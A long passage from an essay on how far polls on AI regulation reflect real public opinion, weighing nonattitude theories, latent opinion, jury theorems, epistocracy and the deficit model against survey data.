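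Smith reports that when pollsters explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points, which is further evidence of hidden nonattitudes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favored compulsory safety standards, 9% opposed them, and 5% gave neither answer. If explicitly offering "don't know" had moved another 25 points to that answer, all from supporters, 61% would still have favored the standards and 9% would have opposed them.

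Random answers split evenly, so if only 9% of those respondents said no, at most 18% can have answered at random. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, the split was 78% to 8%, which puts the limit at 16%. The random answering that Converse described therefore can't account for majorities of this size, though it could account for much of a 43% to 33% split.

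People without an opinion may all lean the same way rather than answer at random, because "yes" sounds friendlier or because something in the questionnaire has pushed them. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when the pollster first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

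That experiment is one of the cases that Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, set out to explain. They thought Converse and Achen had made the same mistake, which was to assume that a person normally has one opinion on an issue. They assumed instead that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, and they called these reasons *considerations*. Zaller developed the idea in a book the same year, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, where it has three steps:

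1. People *receive* political messages, and those who pay more attention receive more of them.
2. They *accept* some messages and reject others, depending on their values and on which side a message seems to come from.
3. When a pollster calls, they *sample* the considerations they have stored up, and answer by averaging across the ones that come to mind. Anything they have thought about recently is more likely to come up.

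The third step explains why people who think about an issue more should give steadier answers. Suppose 72% of the reasons in a person's head favor a policy. If she answers from the first reason that occurs to her, she says yes 72% of the time. If she thinks of three reasons from the same set and goes with the majority, she says yes about 81% of the time.

Zaller and Feldman tested the theory using interviews with the same people in May and June 1987. Besides the usual policy questions, interviewers asked respondents what was going through their minds. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher plainly had opinions, so this wasn't a nonattitude in Converse's sense, and it is hard to attribute the whole reversal to a vague question.

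Like the teacher, between 36% and 48% of respondents, depending on the issue, showed some ambivalence when they reported their thoughts just after answering. About three quarters did when the interviewers made them stop and think before answering. The thoughts people reported just after answering matched their answers closely, with an average correlation of 0.70. This fits the theory but can't prove it, as Zaller and Feldman admit, because people may be justifying an answer they have already given.

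If Zaller is right, the argument for ignoring made-up answers is too quick, because an answer made up on the spot can still express what a person wants. Ruth may form an opinion on AI standards in four seconds from things she has believed for twenty years. Smith had already complained that it was unclear how empty an answer must be to count as a nonattitude. Converse's descriptions seemed to cover people who had never thought about a question but understood it and reacted sincerely. Those people have no prior opinion, but it would be odd to say that their answers have nothing to do with what they want.

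This is only a partial defense of the polls. If Congress had acted on the teacher's answer in May, it would have gone against the one in June, and both were sincere. Kuklinski and Peyton call Zaller's theory "really downbeat" because, according to it, nobody has fixed opinions, not even the well-informed people whom Converse had exempted.

### A question about licensing

Suppose the pollster calls Ruth again and asks whether companies should need a government license to release frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. She has no view on this, but she firmly wants no private company to put her in danger.

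On Converse's account, the respondent's answer about licensing is effectively random, and the pollster should set it aside. Her wish that companies not endanger the public is probably more stable. In Smith's summary of this research, answers are steadier when a question is simple, concrete and close to everyday life. She would probably express that wish every year, but so would nearly everyone else, so Congress would learn about as little from the result as from the finding that 86% wanted an off switch.

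Achen would attribute Ruth's changing answers to the question, which doesn't specify the kind of license. Ruth has a driver's license, which anyone can get by passing a test, and the bar next to her bakery has a liquor license, which the town rations. She says yes if she thinks of the first kind and no if she thinks of the second, because she sees rationing as a favor to whoever got there first. A pollster who said which kind he meant would get a steadier answer.

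On Zaller's account, a poll respondent could understand a question about licensing AI perfectly and still waver. A radio story about an AI breaking into a company's computers gives her a reason to support licensing, while the seven months she once waited for a permit to extend her kitchen give her a reason to oppose it. She says yes if the pollster calls the day after the radio story, and no if he calls the day after a letter from the permit office. She wants to be safe on both days, but she may not think of that on the second.

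I think Zaller's account fits Ruth best, although all three could partly describe a real person like her. The accounts don't cast doubt on the wish, but they give Congress no reason to treat her answer as an instruction to license AI.

### The opinion that does not exist yet

V. O. Key, a Harvard political scientist, thought governments have to pay attention to opinions people don't yet express. Hacker (1962), in a review of Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), quotes his definition of public opinion as the private opinions "which governments find it prudent to heed". Rottinghaus (2009), in *Expanding the Measure of Congruency*, retells the book's story about a burglary. One burglary makes the neighbors hostile, but nothing happens. After a wave of burglaries, they start a movement to get rid of the chief of police. A poll taken after the first burglary might have found no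 opinion about the chief, and a chief who relied on it would have been badly misled.

In 2003, Zaller argued that the idea deserved a more central place in the study of opinion. He thought experienced politicians learn to predict how voters react to certain kinds of events, such as recessions and wars. The opinion that matters to a politician is therefore the one voters will hold at the next election, when they know how a policy has turned out. By 2012, he thought his earlier book had concentrated too much on opinions that leaders can shape and polls can easily measure. He pointed to evidence that party supporters repeat their leaders' positions to pollsters but give them little weight when they vote, and that fear of communism and hatred of taxes had influenced American politics without much help from leaders.

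In Ruth's case, the opinion that counts is the one she would form if something went wrong. Suppose she says no when the pollster asks about licensing AI companies, Congress leaves the companies to police themselves, and one of their systems shuts down the hospital where her father is a patient. She won't remember the poll, but she will want to know who let the company inspect its own work, and she will vote accordingly. A senator who foresaw this would have a reason to support some kind of check on the companies, even though Ruth had no opinion on licensing when she said no to it.

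This is a reason of prudence, because Key was describing what governments find it wise to heed. It becomes a duty only if officials ought to act on what their constituents will think later, which political theorists call anticipatory representation. Electoral prudence also fails where the stakes are largest, because a senator worried only about the next election has no reason to prevent a disaster that would come after she retires or one that would leave no voters alive.

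### Who can say what the public would think

The trouble with latent opinion is that anyone can claim to know it. A safety campaigner can say that voters would never forgive a government that let an AI company cause a disaster, and an industry lobbyist can say the same of one that let China win. No poll result refutes either claim, since both are about opinions that people don't hold yet.

Zaller's own examples have this problem. He says that in 1963 President Kennedy believed voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls showed no such depth of commitment, but Zaller thinks Kennedy was quite possibly right. South Vietnam didn't fall while Kennedy was president, so his belief was never tested. Before the Gulf War, support ranged from 28% to 65% depending on whether pollsters asked about initiating war or using military force. Zaller suggests that the public may nonetheless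 have wanted the war, in that it would have punished a party that refused to fight. The United States did fight, so nobody could observe whether it would have. Zaller concedes that there are "no guarantees for any method".

A claim about latent opinion usually also contains a forecast about AI. Suppose two senators agree that their party would lose 20 points after a serious accident that licensing would have prevented, and 1 point over the cost and delay of licensing. Licensing is then safer for the party if the chance of such an accident before the election is above 5%. If one senator puts the chance at 10% and the other puts it at 1%, the first will say that the public would want licensing and the second will say that it wouldn't. They agree about how voters would react but disagree about how likely an accident is, and voters' future anger is not evidence of that likelihood.

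Rottinghaus measured how well presidents predict public opinion. He took a random sample of presidential policy statements from Eisenhower to Clinton and found 230 on which there had been no poll in the previous year but there was one in the year after. In about 75% of cases, a majority agreed with the president, but he couldn't tell whether presidents had foreseen public opinion or changed it by speaking. The follow-up poll came 122 days after the statement on average, often too soon for people to have felt a policy's effects. Second-term presidents, who couldn't run again, did better than first-term ones, which doesn't fit the theory that politicians predict opinion well because they fear the voters. Even if every match is credited to foresight, presidents were wrong about a quarter of the time, despite having private polling and strong reasons to be right.

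A claim about latent opinion would be easier to test if the person making it predicted which event would change which voters' opinions, by how much and by when. For example, a campaigner who thinks a serious AI accident would turn Republicans in favor of licensing could say now how much their support would rise. If the accident happened and their support didn't change, she would be wrong. Data centers offer a quicker test, because companies are building them in some towns and not others. A pollster could interview people in both kinds of town before and after construction. If opinion changed only in the towns with the noise and higher bills, that would be much better evidence of a latent opinion than a national shift, which a campaign could also have caused.

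Past cases can also help test a claim, if the person making it doesn't choose them. A historian could check whether voters usually punish officials who let a company inspect itself by looking at many industrial accidents, including those after which no one faced consequences. Deliberative polls, which question people before and after balanced briefings and discussion, are a partial test because they can give people the arguments but not the experience of living with the result.

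A cheaper method is to ask an AI model to simulate how ten thousand voters would react to an imaginary accident. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that if researchers replace human answers with generated ones, opinion research could lose its connection to the people it is supposed to represent. The risk seems especially high for latent opinion, because there are no human answers yet to compare with the generated ones. Researchers could test the method on past events, as long as the model hadn't learned from its training data how the public reacted.

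I wouldn't give a claim more than agenda weight until it has passed some test of this sort. A plausible story about how voters would react to an AI accident is a good reason for Congress to find out how likely the accident is, but not a reason to count those voters as supporters of a particular bill.

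## Whether individual errors cancel out in a majority, and what follows if they do not

A poll might be informative even if most respondents know little. If they err in different directions, their mistakes may cancel out when the pollster adds up the answers, and the majority will then be right more often than most of its members. This would be a stronger defense of the AI polls than any so far, because Congress could treat them as evidence of which policy is best, as well as of what people want.

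### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known version of this argument in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, approaching certainty.

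Three voters who are each right 60% of the time will all be right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two of them will be right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). So their majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. A large group can be more accurate than this even if its voters are much weaker. If 1,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and with 10,001 people it is right about 98% of the time. But if 1,001 people each do slightly worse than chance and are right 49% of the time, their majority is right only about 26% of the time, and adding more people lowers that further.

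The theorem only covers questions that have a correct answer. Whether independent safety standards would prevent accidents is such a question, but how much delay people should accept in exchange may not be, and a pollster who asks about standards "even if it slows down AI development" is asking about both. In related theorems, each voter judges only what would be good for her, and under similar assumptions, majority voting tends to find the option that is good for most people. Ruth, the bakery owner, is better placed to judge what would be good for her, though she would still need some idea of what the standards would do. These theorems also ignore how much each person gains or loses, so an option that helps 60 people slightly and ruins the other 40 is still the "correct" one.

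### When random answers cancel

Polls can also be informative even if most respondents do no better than chance, as long as their errors are random. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, drew on hundreds of American surveys going back to 1935. Of 1,128 policy questions asked more than once, 58% never showed a change of 6 percentage points or more. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal short-term swings back and forth, only 18% showed any. Since individuals' answers vary much more than this, Page and Shapiro suggested that random errors and passing changes of mind cancel out across the population.

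Suppose 90 people in 100 know nothing about a policy and answer at random, while the other 10 are well informed and favor it by 7 to 3. The 90 split 45 to 45, so the policy wins by 52 to 48, as most of the informed people wanted. But if the 90 lean 60 to 40 against the policy, only 36 of them support it. Adding the 7 informed supporters gives 43, and the policy loses. It loses whenever more than about 52.2% of the uninformed oppose it.

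Even when errors cancel perfectly, the 10 informed people in the 52 to 48 case decide the result. If they are mostly engineers at AI companies, the pollster will report the engineers' preference as the public's, even after interviewing a perfect cross-section of the country.

Steady results also can't show that errors are cancelling, because a shared mistake that tilts the public 60 to 40 will produce the same split in every survey until someone corrects it. Page and Shapiro's partial answer is that opinion also changes in sensible ways. For example, fewer Americans want to spend money on the space program during a recession. But they found that short-term changes largely follow what people see in the news, especially statements by commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts, and they warn that some of this information is misleading. A majority can therefore react sensibly to the information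 it gets and still be mistaken.

### Estimating what a better-informed public would say

If errors cancelled out, a fully informed public would give roughly the same totals as the actual one. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels tested this on the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Using post-election surveys, he measured how well-informed people voted differently from poorly informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then estimated how each voter would have voted if fully informed. For Ruth, this would roughly mean finding politically knowledgeable women of her age, income and education, and assuming that she would vote as they do if she knew as much.

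On average, a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate was about 10 percentage points off what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out, but not all. Incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better. Bartels later wrote about the study in *How smart is the American voter?*, where he put voters' actual choices about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

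Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, made similar estimates for poll questions on policies such as abortion and taxes. In a 1992 survey with 18 questions about politics, the best-informed quarter of Americans got 15.6 right on average and the least-informed quarter got 2.5. In his simulations, a better-informed public was more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others, so ignorance doesn't consistently help one side. He concludes that polls sometimes represent something like the will of the people but frequently do not. His main worry is that polls can be unfair to groups that know less about politics, because they can reflect those groups' views less than the views of groups that know more.

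Tests of general political knowledge miss errors about particular policy issues, because a person can know which party controls the House without knowing whether crime is rising. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, therefore looked at policy-specific facts, such as the direction of the crime rate and the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. Part of his evidence came from randomized experiments in which only some respondents received a fact. He found that not knowing such facts leads many Americans to hold views they otherwise wouldn't, and that this effect was greatest among people who knew the most about politics in general.

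Gilens's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the simulations. People who follow politics closely may differ from others in temperament or values as well as knowledge, and adjusting for age and income would not remove that difference. The quizzes are also an imperfect measure of knowledge because, as Althaus notes, people may form a judgment from facts they later forget. And the "fully informed" public in the simulations votes like the best-informed people of the day, who can all be wrong about something.

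These estimates still give a rough idea of how much ignorance might matter in the AI polls. Moving 5 points from one side to the other would reduce Quinnipiac's majority for independent safety standards from 86%–9% to 81%–14%, which is still a large majority. The same shift would turn Napolitan's 43%–33% result, on whether loose or strict regulation is the bigger risk, into a tie. But voters have far more experience of presidents than of AI, so the errors in AI polls could be much larger than 5 points.

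### When everyone hears the same stories

Public opinion on AI probably violates Condorcet's assumption of independence more badly than his other assumptions. People who never talk to each other can still make related errors, because they may all have relied on the same source.

Suppose everyone's opinion on whether AI companies need outside checks comes from one radio story about an AI breaking into a company's computers. The story has a 70% chance of being accurate, which would give each listener a 60% chance of reaching the right view, and a 30% chance of being misleading, which would lower each listener's chance to 40%. Overall, each listener is right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). If 1,001 listeners made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But because they all rely on the same story, the majority is almost certainly right if the story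 is accurate and almost certainly wrong if it is misleading. The majority is therefore right about 70% of the time, and polling more listeners would not raise that figure.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a version of the jury theorem that allows for shared influences. As long as these influences help people more often than they mislead them, a large crowd is still more reliable than a small group. But even a very large crowd can't be more reliable than the information its members share.

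This limit matters more for AI than for many other issues. Voters can check a claim about inflation against their own grocery bills, but hardly any of them have watched someone test a frontier AI model. Much of the warning and reassurance they hear about AI probably comes through the news from a fairly small number of companies, researchers and campaigners.

The size of the majorities also suggests a shared influence. If each of Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents independently had a 51% chance of choosing the right answer, the result would almost certainly have been within a few points of an even split. A result of 86% means either that individual respondents were very likely to be right or that something pushed most of them in the same direction. That influence could have been a misleading story or a belief like Ruth's about inspections, which she formed long before she heard of AI, and the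 poll result can't show which.

Agreement is better evidence when people get their information from different sources. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If the two groups follow different news outlets, no single outlet can have misled them both, though the outlets may all have been repeating claims from the same executives.

People are also more likely to do better than chance on broad questions than on narrow ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel, which may easily recognize that temperatures will rise but not that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. The public could well be right that AI companies need outside checks, but it has no particular chance of choosing the right computing power threshold for requiring a license.

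### Giving more power to people who know more

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the public's errors are systematic, at least in economics. His main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked about 1,500 ordinary Americans and 250 economists the same questions. The public blamed foreign competition, high profits and machines that replace workers for the country's economic problems much more than the economists did. The economists might have disagreed because they were richer or had safer jobs, so Caplan estimated what ordinary people would say if they had an economist's training but kept their own incomes, jobs and politics. Most of the gap remained. His explanation is that voters can go on believing whatever they find comfortable, because one vote hardly ever decides an election and a false belief therefore has almost no consequences for the voter who holds it. A wrong answer in a poll affects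 the person who gives it even less.

The question about machines is the closest to AI. In 1996 economists could point to two centuries in which machines had destroyed some jobs and created others. They had no experience of machines that might do nearly all the work people do, so their answers are weak evidence that people who now fear for their jobs are mistaken.

The philosopher Jason Brennan uses findings like these to defend *epistocracy*, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. The defendant could justly refuse to accept the verdict, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an electorate that decides important matters in ignorance. His proposals include giving extra votes to people who pass a test and letting a council of well-informed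 citizens veto laws. Another is to let everyone vote, quiz them, record their demographic characteristics, and enact what a statistical model estimates the same population would have chosen with a perfect score. This would use Bartels's calculation to make political decisions. Any error in the model would then affect the law, and whoever wrote the quiz would have a great deal of power.

The mathematics partly supports epistocrats. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, which is better than the 1,001 voters at 51% but worse than 10,001 of them. If everyone's reliability were known and their errors were independent, the best voting rule would give more weight to more reliable people and reverse the votes of people who do worse than chance. But experts who trained together and read the same papers will share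 errors too.

David Estlund, also a philosopher, accepts that some citizens know better than others, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this entitles them to rule. Suppose a retired engineer who lives next door understands Ruth's ovens better than she does. He can advise her, but he can't walk into the bakery and turn them off. The town's inspector can, even if he knows less than the engineer, because the law gives him that power. Estlund also argues that nobody can identify the competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so the people an epistocracy excluded could fairly object to being ruled by the rest. People who pass a test may share a bias that the test doesn't detect.

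Brennan can answer that nobody has shown beyond reasonable doubt that the majority is competent either, and that the majority also rules people who object. Estlund replies that the cases differ because giving everyone an equal vote doesn't require the government to declare some citizens the betters of others. His reply is persuasive if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants unequal power, but less so to someone who has suffered from a bad decision and only wants to know which system makes fewer.

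In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group's intelligence depends on how differently its members think, as well as on how able each of them is, and that much research on public opinion considers only ability. For example, suppose a safety test would delay an AI model by 10 weeks. One amateur guesses 6 weeks and another guesses 18, so their average is 12. Two specialists who use the same method both guess 13. Each specialist is closer to the truth than either amateur, but the amateurs' average is closer than the specialists'. Leaving a decision to better-informed people also has a drawback because, as *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013) points out, a citizen who abstains deprives the electorate of whatever she knows.

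The amateurs did well because one guessed too low and the other too high. If both had heard the same exaggerated story about delays, they might have guessed 18 and 20, and their different ways of thinking would have helped little. Diversity also helps a group more when its members can hear and correct one another, which poll respondents never do. Landemore's argument is therefore a better defense of elections and citizens' assemblies, where people can argue before deciding, than of a telephone survey about AI.

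### Discounting a poll and taking away a vote

Althaus points out that an election produces a collective decision, whereas a poll only produces information about collective preferences. Brennan wants to change who makes the decisions. A senator who gives little weight to a poll on AI doesn't change who decides, and Ruth can still vote against her in November. Estlund's objection therefore doesn't apply to the senator, because she is judging the quality of evidence and claims no authority over Ruth beyond what the voters gave her. The senator can accept everything Bartels and Caplan found about systematic error and still reject epistocracy.

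How much she should discount the poll depends on what she knows about the error. She can discount answers that rest on a particular false belief, such as the one about data centers and water. If she merely suspects the public is wrong about something to do with AI, she has a reason to rely less on the poll as evidence of how dangerous AI is, but she can still use it as evidence of what her constituents want now.

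Ignoring polls would also leave some people with less influence than others. The political scientist Sidney Verba, whom Althaus quotes, values surveys because they give every citizen an equal chance of being heard, whereas organized groups with more money have more influence. Elections do little to correct this while AI ranks low among voters' priorities. If Congress stopped reading the polls, it would still hear from AI companies and campaign groups, but much less from people like Ruth.

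## Whether more knowledge would remove the fear

Bartels and Gilens found that ignorance changes what people say they want. Some scientists and officials have gone further and argued that ignorance mostly makes people afraid. Scholars call this theory the *deficit model*, after the public's supposed lack of knowledge. Its causal claim is that people fear a technology because they understand it too little, so teaching them would reduce the fear and bring their views closer to those of experts. Its normative claim is that a government may set the fear aside because it comes from ignorance.

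A person can believe that more knowledge would remove the fear of AI without believing that policymakers should discount low-information opinion. Andrew Ng comes close to making the first claim when he argues that much of the fear comes from mistaken beliefs about data centers and layoffs.

### The Bodmer report

The deficit model developed alongside the public understanding of science movement, in which British scientists tried to teach the public more about their work. In 1985 a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote the movement's founding document, the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science*. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *“The Public Understanding of Science” – a generation on* that British scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years, and the Royal Society thought it had to do something about public ignorance and indifference.

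Bodmer's group argued that hostility to science weakened British industry, and that some basic knowledge would make the world seem "less threatening". They thought people who demanded perfectly safe medicines or nuclear plants misunderstood risk. To show how badly people compare dangers, they quoted Richard Peto's estimate that of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, one will be murdered, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking.

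This is close to the causal claim, but the group did not make the normative one. They wrote that wider understanding would not automatically produce agreement, and that society must decide whether the benefits of research justify methods such as animal experiments. They also admitted that nearly all existing surveys measured attitudes to science rather than understanding of it, which left them with little evidence that one affected the other. A 1997 review in Times Higher Education, *Big ideas in the vernacular*, called the report "long on assertions but short on evidence".

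The Royal Society noted in 2026 that a House of Lords committee had criticized the deficit model in 2000 for treating the public as a passive audience. That criticism is about how scientists treat people, so the model's claim that more knowledge would remove the fear could still be true.

### Sheep farmers and radioactive rain

The best-known case against the deficit model comes from Cumbria, in the north of England, where rain brought down radioactive cesium after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Scientists and ministers first called the effects negligible. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected hills for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* reports that restrictions across the United Kingdom affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep.

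The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), he explains that the scientists had based their three-week forecast on clay soils, which bind cesium and keep it out of plants. The soil in the Cumbrian hills is acid peat, where the cesium stayed mobile, so the grass took it up again and the sheep went on eating it.

The farmers knew things about sheep that the scientists didn't. The scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on fenced plots and put sheep inside to test whether it would bind the cesium. The farmers warned them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. They also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, though one farmer said the lambs would have reduced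 it to a desert in days.

Many farmers also suspected that the cesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had kept much about a 1957 reactor fire secret. Scientists tested this by comparing two radioactive forms of cesium. One decays much faster than the other, so the ratio of the slow form to the fast one rises as contamination ages. They expected a ratio of about 10 to 1 from Sellafield and 2 to 1 from Chernobyl, and said the samples pointed to Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half of the cesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore partly right, though they had based their suspicion on the authorities' record rather than on isotope measurements.

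Local knowledge did correct the experts about the fences and the grass, as people often say when they retell this story. But the farmers didn't discover the mistake about the soil, which came to light because the radiation readings stayed high. Some farmers also believed in a deliberate conspiracy, which Wynne's interviews don't prove. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical review of a book that uses the Cumbrian study as a model, says that the local people in the book's cases had great difficulty understanding the science.

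Wynne's study is good evidence that distrust can have causes other than ignorance. A course in nuclear physics would not have made the farmers forget the 1957 Windscale fire, or that sheep restrictions meant to last three weeks had lasted years. One case can't show how often this happens, though. Most people who answer AI polls also lack expertise comparable to the farmers' knowledge of sheep. A teacher may know better than an engineer how chatbots affect homework, but she can't learn from the classroom whether a frontier model is safe. People without technical training can still notice when a company's assurances turn out to be wrong.

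### Quiz scores and attitudes

If ignorance causes fear, people who know more science should be less afraid of it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 193 national surveys from 40 countries. It compared people's scores on true-or-false questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, with their attitudes to science, holding age, sex and education constant.

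The average effect was small, at 0.08 on a scale where 0 means that knowledge makes no difference. If scores and attitudes both follow a bell curve, someone who scores better than 84% of the population on the quiz will on average be more favorable to science than about 53% of people. Someone of the same age, sex and education who scores better than only 16% will on average be more favorable than about 47%.

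The effect depended on the subject. General knowledge predicted favorable attitudes to science as a whole somewhat better (0.14), and did about as well for nuclear power. It predicted almost nothing about attitudes to genetically modified food, and the relation was slightly negative for environmental science.

The link is small on average but very widespread. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that people who know more about science tend to view it more positively in all but one of 144 countries. Neither study shows that teaching people would change their minds, since people who already like science probably learn more of it. Allum and colleagues deliberately avoid causal claims.

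Climate change is a useful test because climate experts think the public worries too little. If the deficit model is right and knowledge brings people closer to the experts' view, people who know more should worry more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. People with higher scores were slightly less concerned, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers.

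The researchers then divided people by worldview. Those who favored equality and collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and those who favored social hierarchy and individual freedom from interference rated it at 3.15. Concern rose slightly with knowledge and skill in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell in the second (−0.12). The best-informed people were therefore the most divided, as they also were on nuclear power.

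Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people stand to lose. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who says he is alarmed about the climate may lose friends, while his opinion alone has no effect on the climate. It makes sense for him to believe what his friends believe, and a good education makes him better at finding arguments for those beliefs. They present this explanation as provisional and in need of experiments. Knowledge accounts for little of the division, because correlations of 0.08 and −0.12 are very small compared with the gap between 7.4 and 3.15. But the study counts heavily against the hope that more science education would close such a gap.

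Americans have not yet divided over AI along party lines, since majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. If views on AI become a sign of party loyalty, as President Trump's talk of a hoax might encourage, teaching people about AI could drive the parties further apart.

### What AI experts think

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) provides the evidence on AI that best fits the deficit model. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

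| Answer | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be good for the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Regulation is more likely to fall short than go too far | about 60% | 56% |

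The gap in optimism is very large and has probably not closed since. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 about AI's impact over the next ten years, 17% expected it to be positive, the same share as in the earlier survey, which asked about the next twenty.

Knowledge may explain some of the gap, but the experts differ from the public in other ways too. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Those figures imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected AI to be good for the country. But people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and some of them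 profit from it. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who work for companies. Both groups know a lot about AI, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain why they disagree.

Expertise doesn't make people calmer about everything, either. The experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect truck drivers to lose jobs. If the public shared the experts' beliefs, they would be more hopeful about the country but also more worried about truck drivers losing jobs.

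The experts were about as likely as the public to fear that regulation would not go far enough. Being hopeful about AI and wanting rules for it are separate attitudes, and the reasons for one need not bear on the other. Suppose a programmer expects AI to bring her $1,000 a year in benefits and $200 in harm, and thinks a safety rule would halve the harm at a cost to her of $30. She should want the rule even though she is an optimist, because it would leave her $70 better off. Her neighbor is a pessimist who expects $200 in benefits and $1,000 in harm, but he has no reason to want the rule because he thinks it would do nothing. A good course on AI might make him more hopeful and also persuade him that the rule would work.

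The public and AI researchers sometimes disagree about regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that 66% of the public but only 41% of AI researchers wanted immediate regulation of AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that feel something. However, more AI researchers (78%) than members of the public (70%) rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems.

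### Whether using AI or knowing about it makes a difference

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 American adults in 2026, and more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist who worked on the survey, was surprised that daily users of AI and people who view it positively also wanted regulation.

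Experience with AI seems to make a small difference. In the summer wave of its survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 71% of people who don't use AI thought the government had regulated it too little, compared with 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. If every non-user became a heavy user and came to think as heavy users do, support for more regulation would fall by a few points but remain a clear majority. Growing familiarity hasn't made the country as a whole less worried, either. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

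People can use AI without understanding it, however, just as they can drive for years without learning how an engine works. Surveys about AI often ask people to rate their own knowledge, which may mostly measure confidence. For example, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a German survey that asked 1,506 people how well informed they felt. Their support for legal requirements depended strongly on their politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people supported regulation more after learning of specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems.

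Self-ratings have some value, since Sturgis and colleagues found the same positive relation between knowledge and attitudes toward science whether they used quiz scores or people's own estimates. The evidence on AI is more mixed. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys, concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. In an experiment in seven countries, people who knew more about AI favored regulation more. So ignorance may partly explain people's gloom about AI, but there is little sign that it makes them want regulation.

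### Fears that rest on mistakes

Defenders of the deficit model can reply that general quizzes test the wrong knowledge, since being wrong about antibiotics gives nobody a reason to fear a data center. Allum and colleagues found that knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to genetically modified food, though general knowledge did not. Their published coefficients add up to an effect of about 0.07, which is still small. One of the quiz questions asked whether ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do. A shopper who believes this has an understandable reason to avoid modified tomatoes, and a short biology lesson would remove that reason.

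A population average can also hide a large effect on the people who hold a particular false belief. Suppose one person in ten opposes a technology only because of one false belief, and correcting it would win over half of them. National opposition would fall by only 5 percentage points. Gilens's experiments show that people do change their minds when corrected, and people who attend balanced briefings on AI policy also revise some of their opinions.

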